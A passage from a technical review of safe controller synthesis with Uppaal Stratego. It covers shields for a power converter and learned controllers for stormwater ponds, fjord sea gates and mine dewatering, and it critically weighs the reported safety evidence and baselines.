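$$\text{storing:}\quad L\frac{di}{dt} = 10, \quad C\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{v}{R}; \qquad \text{releasing:}\quad L\frac{di}{dt} = 10 - v, \quad C\frac{dv}{dt} = i - \frac{v}{R}.$$

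While the coil stores energy, the capacitor feeds the load alone and the voltage falls. The ideal circuit has to spend a third of its time storing energy to hold an average of 15 volts.

The converter's output voltage must stay within 0.5 volts of 15, and the 2025 paper by Brorholt and colleagues also sets a safe range for the current. Even when the voltage is in range, the controller may be unable to keep it there. Suppose the load has 30 ohms, the voltage is 14.6 and the coil carries 0.3 amperes. The load draws 0.49 amperes, more than the coil carries, so the voltage falls whichever action the controller takes. If the current cannot build up before the voltage reaches 14.5, no policy can prevent the violation. The shield therefore has to act earlier, while the coil still has enough current.

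The cost is the accumulated voltage error plus the number of switches. There is a trade-off between the two, because frequent switching keeps the voltage close to 15 while rare switching lets it drift further. The table lists the computing time for each grid and number of samples per dimension, and marks the two cases without a shield.

| Cell width | Cells | 2 samples | 3 samples | 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
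| 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s | no shield (1 min 50 s) | no shield (3 min 30 s) |
| 0.02 | 1.7 million | 3 min 43 s | 8 min 59 s | 18 min 11 s |
| 0.01 | 7.0 million | 15 min 48 s | 38 min 26 s | 1 h 19 min |

All seven shields passed a million runs with the random controller, which again supports a safety probability of at least 99.9995 per cent per run. This is much weaker evidence of safety for the converter than for the pump. Brorholt and colleagues measured the converter's cost over runs of 120 microseconds. If the safety tests used runs of the same length, a million runs add up to two minutes of operation, and the bound is consistent with one violation every 24 seconds. A converter that runs for years would need a far longer test or a proof.

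The ranking of costs was the same as for the pump.

The model represents a real circuit, but the controllers ran only in simulation. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2024) released their code, which runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics card. The longest experiment takes about 80 hours.

### When more samples remove the shield

On the coarsest converter grid, two samples per dimension produce a shield only because they miss some transitions. Three or four samples per dimension show that the initial state is unsafe.

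With two samples per dimension, all the samples lie at the corners of the cell. Three or four evenly spaced samples per dimension include those corners, so they produce the same transitions and possibly more. Extra transitions can only shrink the winning region, and here they shrank it until it no longer contained the initial state. Every sampled transition is real, so the complete game on this grid includes all the transitions of the three-sample game and has no shield for the initial state either.

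The converter itself can probably be kept safe starting from that state, since the finer grids do yield shields. The coarse grid makes the plant look harder to control than it is, as it did for the walker. Using two samples misses some transitions, which partly offsets this effect. The resulting shield passed its tests, but no theorem guarantees its safety.

Most missing transitions may change nothing, but in this case they decided whether a shield existed at all. If sampling finds no shield for a grid, more samples cannot change that result, so the pump's coarse grid needed no further runs after two samples per dimension had failed. If sampling does find a shield, more samples may still remove it. The converter's two finer grids kept a shield as the samples rose from two to four, which is better evidence than a clean test alone, although it does not show that the allowed actions stayed the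 same.

The remedy is a better grid, which need not have more cells. The 2023 method used the same cell width for every variable, whereas Uppaal Coshy lets the user choose a width for each one. In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues used Uppaal Coshy to compute a converter shield with 136,800 cells, less than half the number in the coarsest 2023 grid. The computation took about 24 minutes with three samples per dimension and 20 random repetitions of each, and the initial state stayed safe. The different cell shape is a likely reason, but the tool's random draws may also have missed rare transitions that would remove this shield too.

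## Stormwater ponds and mine drainage

For the oil pump and the converter, a shield removed unsafe actions before learning began. Researchers have also applied Uppaal Stratego to ponds, sea gates and mines, where the hard requirement usually concerns the water level. In most of these studies the learner may take any action and is penalized for violations, so safety depends on the size of the penalty and how well the learner has learned. Authors call a controller "safe" whether a shield enforces the requirement or a penalty only discourages violations. All the results below come from simulation.

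### A pond that should be both full and empty

A stormwater pond collects rain from streets and roofs and releases it slowly into a stream. This protects the stream from sudden floods and gives polluted particles time to settle on the bottom. Water stays in the pond for roughly the stored volume divided by the outflow, so the pond cleans best when it is full and releases little. But a full pond has no room for the next rain, and an overflow sends a lot of water into the stream at once. Most ponds have an outlet with a maximum flow that is fixed regardless of the weather.

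Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, modelled a pond near Aarhus in Denmark as a hybrid MDP. Their forecast is a list of dry and rainy intervals. Each interval has a shortest and a longest duration, about 10 per cent either side of the expected one, and the rain's intensity varies by 10 per cent too. The first rain, for example, starts after 210 to 256 minutes and lasts 27 to 33. In each run the simulator draws the actual values at random, and the water then follows the equations

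$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \text{rain} - kS, \qquad Q_{\text{in}} = k\,S\,A, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $S$ is the depth of rainwater lying on the urban area $A$, $k$ is the rate at which this water runs off, and $V$ is the volume of water in the pond. The volume stays constant when the pond is full and inflow exceeds outflow, or when it is at its permanent minimum and outflow exceeds inflow.

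The cost grows at a rate of $1 - w/W$ per minute, where $w$ is the level above the minimum and $W$ is its maximum of 3 metres. The rate is therefore 1 when the pond is empty and 0 when it is full. The controller chooses a small, medium or large outflow only once an hour because the valve has little power available.

Goorden and colleagues had no archive of past forecasts, so they made their own from the rain measured on 5 to 7 September 2019. These forecasts are better than real ones because they give the learner the correct number of showers and their approximate times.

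### From a guarantee to a price

In their 2021 study, Goorden and colleagues aimed to guarantee that the pond never overflows. They planned to learn a policy under the most permissive safe strategy, as is usual with Uppaal Stratego. In the implementation, however, they made "no overflow by the end of the three days" part of the learning query and set the learner to look for 40 successful runs among at most 100. This search can find a good policy, but it does not check every rainfall that the forecast allows.

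Three years later, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal control strategies for stormwater detention ponds*, gave up the guarantee. They explain that Uppaal Stratego can compute a safe strategy if the model can be written as a timed game with whole-number bounds, which is hard for a system with differential equations. Instead they added the overflow duration $o$ to the settling cost $c$ and minimised

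$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(c + \alpha\, o), \qquad \alpha = 10{,}000.$$

A minute of overflow thus costs as much as 10,000 minutes with an empty pond. They state plainly that this gives no safety guarantee.

| Study | Initial level | Settling cost with fixed outflow | Settling cost with learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 cm | 2,026 | 2,480 | +22% |
| 2021 | 0 cm | 2,945 | 2,409 | −18% |
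| 2024 | 100 cm | 2,015 | 2,157 | +7% |
| 2024 | 0 cm | 2,945 | 2,189 | −26% |

When the pond starts at 100 centimetres, the learned controller keeps the water lower to make room for rain, which reduces settling somewhat. In the 2021 study, the water level averaged 128 centimetres with this controller and 159 with the fixed outflow. When the pond starts empty, it has spare capacity, and the controller holds back more water than the fixed outlet does.

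In the 2021 simulations starting from 100 centimetres, the fixed outlet overflowed for 1.8 minutes on average, while the learned controller prevented overflows. In 2024 the probability of an overflow, at 95 per cent confidence, was between 10 and 19 per cent with the fixed outlet and between 0 and 5 per cent with the learned controller. For the pond that starts empty, the range was 0 to 5 per cent with the fixed outlet and 0 to 7.7 per cent with the learned controller. Goorden and colleagues interpret this as a slightly higher risk. Unlike a shield, a penalty for overflow permits that kind of trade-off. However, the ranges overlap and rest on few runs. An upper limit of 5 per cent takes only 72 runs without an overflow, whereas the shields for the pump and the converter each passed a million runs.

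The comparison with the fixed outlet is also uneven. In the 2024 study the fixed outflow is two-thirds of the 95 litres per second that the permit allows, and the learned controller's large setting uses the full 95. Some of its advantage may simply come from having a larger outlet. (The 2021 paper describes the fixed outflow as the full 95, which would put the large setting above the permit. But the cost of the fixed outlet from an empty pond is 2,945 in both papers, so the later description probably fits both.)

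Both papers give the urban area as 0.59 hectares, which must be wrong. That is about the size of the pond itself. Even if rainfall is read in the larger of the two units that the papers use, three days of rain would raise the pond by only about 6 centimetres, far too little for an overflow.

### Can the pond be saved from 150 centimetres?

With an initial level of 150 centimetres, the 2021 query found no solution. Goorden and colleagues concluded that no safe strategy exists and suggested using this result as a flood warning. But failing to learn a safe policy does not prove that none exists. In 2024 they let a controller choose among the three settings at random, and the pond overflowed in 95 to 100 per cent of runs, so they concluded that an overflow is very likely whatever the strategy.

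This doesn't follow either. A random controller releases 92 per cent of the medium outflow on average, while the large setting releases 150 per cent. The large setting can lower the level by about 1.5 metres in the roughly 25 hours between the second and third showers.

A better test is to simulate the controller that always chooses the large setting. In this model, a larger outflow now never leads to a higher level later, so no other controller is less likely to overflow. The same fact would give the pond a simple shield, which would allow a setting if the pond cannot overflow when the controller uses it for an hour and the large one from then on, under any rainfall within the forecast's limits. Checking this still requires the worst-case rainfall, but not solving a game over all the controller's future choices. The guarantee would hold only while rainfall stays within the forecast's limits,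 which a real storm can exceed.

### Learning again every hour

A policy learned for one three-day forecast is of little use on the fourth day, so Goorden and colleagues also tested online control, in which the controller learns a new policy every hour from the latest water level and forecast. For this test, they replaced the simple model of the plant with the US Environmental Protection Agency's stormwater simulator, which traces flows through pipes and streams in detail. The learner still used the simple model, which differs from the simulated plant, so this test is harder than the offline one.

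The test used a different pond, 2 metres deep, and covered 5 to 23 September 2019. The pond overflowed for 24.1 hours with the fixed outlet and 1.2 hours with the learned controller, which also lowered the settling cost by 29 per cent. However, the fixed outlet releases at most 32 litres per second, while the learned controller can release 98 and the permit allows 100. A fixed outlet near the permitted flow would have overflowed less and allowed less settling, so both improvements probably depend on the choice of baseline.

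How far ahead the learner should look depends on how much computation it can do. With three settings and one choice per hour, there are 729 sequences for 6 hours, 531,441 for 12 hours and 387 million for 18 hours. Goorden and colleagues gave the learner the same number of simulated runs for each. With 6 hours it kept the pond fuller, failed to anticipate the heavy rain of 10 September and overflowed as soon as the rain began. With 18 hours it kept the water lower than with 12 for much of the period. Each hourly update took 8.5 seconds on an ordinary computer, but many ponds have no connection to the power grid and could not run such a computer.

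### Noisy sensors and connected ponds

The controllers so far know the exact water level. Kim, Goorden and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling stormwater detention ponds under partial observability*, studied controllers that receive only noisy measurements, with the aim of helping operators weigh a sensor's price against its accuracy. In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Kim, Larsen and colleagues added a random error to each reading. With normally distributed errors, the accumulated cost rose steadily with the standard deviation:

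| Standard deviation of the error | Cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,074 ± 9 | |
| 5 | 3,190 ± 37 | 4% |
| 10 | 3,323 ± 82 | 8% |
| 15 | 3,575 ± 138 | 16% |

The cost combines overflow with lost settling, so these figures alone do not show how much of the increase is a loss of safety. To rule out overflow, a shield would need a limit on the sensor error. The workshop paper also models errors that are uniformly distributed between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For such a sensor, the shield could add $\epsilon$ to each reading and treat the result as the true level. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so with them a shield could only bound the probability of an overflow.

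Several ponds may also share one stream. In *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, Kim, Larsen and colleagues modelled three ponds along the Giber Å, a stream near Aarhus. Each pond is 2 metres deep and has an outlet that is open, half open or closed for an hour at a time. Neither the ponds nor the stream should overflow, the ponds should hold as much water as possible, and the stream should stay near a target level. The cost function again includes overflow, with a penalty factor of, for example, 10,000.

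The researchers used a 12-hour storm to compare three ways of learning to control the ponds. A central controller observes everything and sets all the outlets. Decentralised controllers each control one pond and learn from a model of only that pond and the stream. Compositional controllers also control one pond each, but learn in a model of the whole system, in which the other ponds follow the policies learned in the previous round.

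| Control | Overflow from ponds (m³) | Overflow from stream (m³) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0 | 955 |
| Compositional | 0 | 0 | 503 |
| Decentralised | 6,019 | 0 | 379 |
| Outlets always open | 0 | 12,690 | |
| Outlets always half open | 3,826 | 9,443 | |

Each pond under decentralised control spilled 2,006 cubic metres, 1.4 times its capacity. The compositional controllers avoided this, but their settling cost was 12 per cent higher than the central controller's. The computation times are for 1,000 learning runs. If they cover the whole 12-hour test, the compositional method needed 42 minutes for each hourly update, while the central method needed 80 minutes, which is too slow.

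The compositional shields for platoons of cars come with a proof because the cars have a fixed order and each relies only on guarantees from cars earlier in that order. The ponds have no such order. Each pond's policy depends on the others' previous policies, which also change. Kim and colleagues note that repeated rounds may never converge, so they stop after a fixed number. The resulting policy is good for this storm but is not guaranteed to be good for the next one.

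### Sea gates with both kinds of safety

Ringkøbing Fjord on the Danish west coast connects to the North Sea through 14 gates, which operators open and close by hand. Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, list three safety requirements for them:

- The fjord's level must stay between 0 and 0.25 metres above a reference height.
- Sea water may enter only when the wind is at least 8 metres per second, so that it mixes properly, although one gate may stay open for fish.
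- The gates must be closed when the water levels on the two sides differ by more than 1 metre, because the force could damage them.

The model enforces the rules on wind and level difference. Every ten minutes the controller chooses whether to have zero, one or 14 gates open, and the model allows only the choices that these rules permit at that moment. This is easy because both rules can be checked against the current readings. The wind or the sea can still change before the next reading.

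Keeping the fjord's level within the permitted range requires planning ahead, since a choice made today may cause a violation tomorrow. Kristjansen and colleagues set a penalty of $10^6$ for each minute outside the range and 20 for each change of the gates. They leave adding a shield to future work.

They tested the controllers on three 3-day periods from 2018, with normal, low and high sea levels. As a baseline, they wrote a fixed set of rules with the Danish Coastal Authority that ignores the forecast. The baseline kept the fjord in range 63, 82 and 77 per cent of the time, and the learned controllers kept it in range 100 per cent of the time. The baseline's lowest level was only 1 millimetre below the range in the first period and 2 millimetres below it in the second. The serious breach was in the third period, when the level reached 0.27 metres. This fits the baseline's rules, which let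 the sea in whenever the fjord is below 0.25 metres and the wind is strong enough. Streams then keep raising the level behind closed gates, by about 2.6 centimetres a day in January. The learned controller left more room for this water, and the level peaked at 0.17 metres. But the learned controllers moved the gates more often, 40 times instead of 26 in the normal period.

Kristjansen and colleagues trained and tested the learner on the same three days, with the sea level varied by at most half a centimetre. They trained three controllers for each period and kept the best. To test the effect of the penalty for violations, they trained 50 controllers for each period at each of six penalties from 10 to $10^6$. The worst controller was out of range 0.55 per cent of the time, by a few millimetres, and almost all violations occurred at penalties below 1,000.

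### Pumping water out of a mine

Water constantly seeps into underground mines, and deep mines pump it out in stages, from a reservoir at the bottom to one on a higher level and so on up to the surface. Each pump empties one reservoir and fills the next, so a controller has to coordinate pumping across the levels.

The usual controller, like Hydac's Bang-Bang controller, switches a pump on when the reservoir reaches an upper mark and off at a lower mark, regardless of electricity prices. In a day-ahead market, the price for each hour of the next day is known in advance, so a mine with spare room in its reservoirs can delay pumping until electricity is cheaper.

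Suppose a mine reservoir holds 800 cubic metres between its lower and upper safety limits, 100 flow in every hour, and the pump removes 300 an hour. The pump then has to run 8 hours a day. If an hour of pumping costs 1 during the 8 night hours and 4 at other times, a controller that ignores prices does about a third of its pumping at night, and the power costs about 24 a day. A better controller lowers the water to the lower limit by morning and lets it reach the upper limit by evening. It still has to pump for 2 hours and 40 minutes during the day, because 1,600 cubic metres flow in and the reservoir can hold only half of that. The daily cost falls to 16. A larger reservoir would reduce it further, so the safety limits determine how much a mine can save.

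Naeem, Seceleanu and colleagues (2026) applied shielded learning to an industrial mine drainage problem in *Efficient Multi-level Mine Dewatering Using UPPAAL Stratego*. One of them works at the engineering company ABB, according to the FM 2026 *Industry Day* programme (2026). Their learner trains on forecast inflows and day-ahead electricity prices to minimise pumping costs while switching pumps rarely. A pre-shield blocks unsafe transitions during training, so the training objective needs no penalty for flooding. In the pond studies, the learner minimises an objective that combines settling with a made-up penalty for overflow.

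In simulation, the learned controller used up to 40 per cent less energy than the threshold controller, and the mine stayed safe in every scenario. Pumping at cheaper hours cannot explain the energy saving on its own. In the example above, it cuts the bill by a third, but the pump still runs 8 hours a day because it lifts the same water the same distance. To use less energy, a controller has to run the pumps more efficiently, lift the water less far or leave more of it in the reservoirs at the end of the simulation.

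### What the mine's shield is proved to do

Naeem and colleagues prove that their pre-shield is "maximally permissive with respect to a monotonicity safety objective", so it blocks no more actions than this objective requires. The term "monotonicity safety objective" has no standard definition. It can naturally be read as a rule about the direction of change, for example that a reservoir's level must not rise further when it is above the upper mark or fall further when it is below the lower mark.

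Under this reading, let $\mathcal{S}(s)$ be the set of pump settings that respect the rule during the next step for every inflow that the model allows. If $\mathcal{S}(s)$ is never empty, every state is winning and the computation needs no iteration. The most permissive shield then allows exactly $\mathcal{S}(s)$, because any other setting may break the rule within that step. But $\mathcal{S}(s)$ can be empty in a mine with several levels. Suppose two reservoirs are above their upper marks, the lower pump moves 300 cubic metres an hour when it is on, and the upper pump can lift only 250. The upper reservoir rises if the lower pump is on, and the lower reservoir rises if it is off. The shield then has to look ahead to prevent this situation, as the shield of the small tank does.

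Under this reading, the shield is also stricter than flood prevention requires, because a reservoir just above its mark could often rise for another hour without harm while the mine waits for a lower price. Naeem and colleagues may define their objective differently, for instance by using the fact that less water is always safer, as in the pond.

Real mines can have conflicting requirements. In the Minepump benchmark, a standard test problem for synthesis, the pump must run when the water is high and must not run when methane is present. The original specification assumes that these conditions never coincide, but Georgescu and colleagues built a simulated version in which they can. Water is high from level 10, the limit is 18, and up to 2 units flow in per step. A methane episode lasts 4 steps on average, so at full inflow an average episode raises the water from level 10 to the limit. While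 both conditions hold, no pump setting satisfies both rules, so a shield that relies on the original assumption has no correct action.

The table lists how each plant in this section handles its hard requirement.

| Plant | Hard requirement | Cost | Type of guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pond, 2021 | no overflow | lost settling | none proved; condition in the learning query | simulation of 3 days |
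| Single pond, 2024 | no overflow | lost settling | none; overflow priced | simulation of 3 days, and of 18 days in a separate simulator |
| Pond with noisy sensor | no overflow | lost settling | none; overflow priced | simulation |
| Three connected ponds | no overflow from ponds or stream | lost settling, stream off target | none; overflow priced | simulation of a 12-hour storm |
| Fjord gates: water level | 0 to 0.25 m | waiting boats, blocked fish, gate changes | none; violations priced | simulation of three 3-day periods |
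| Fjord gates: wind and level difference | no inflow in weak wind except through one gate; gates closed above 1 m difference | as above | enforced at each decision | same simulations |
| Mine reservoirs | safe reservoir levels | electricity, pump switching | enforced by a pre-shield, proved maximally permissive for its objective | simulation |
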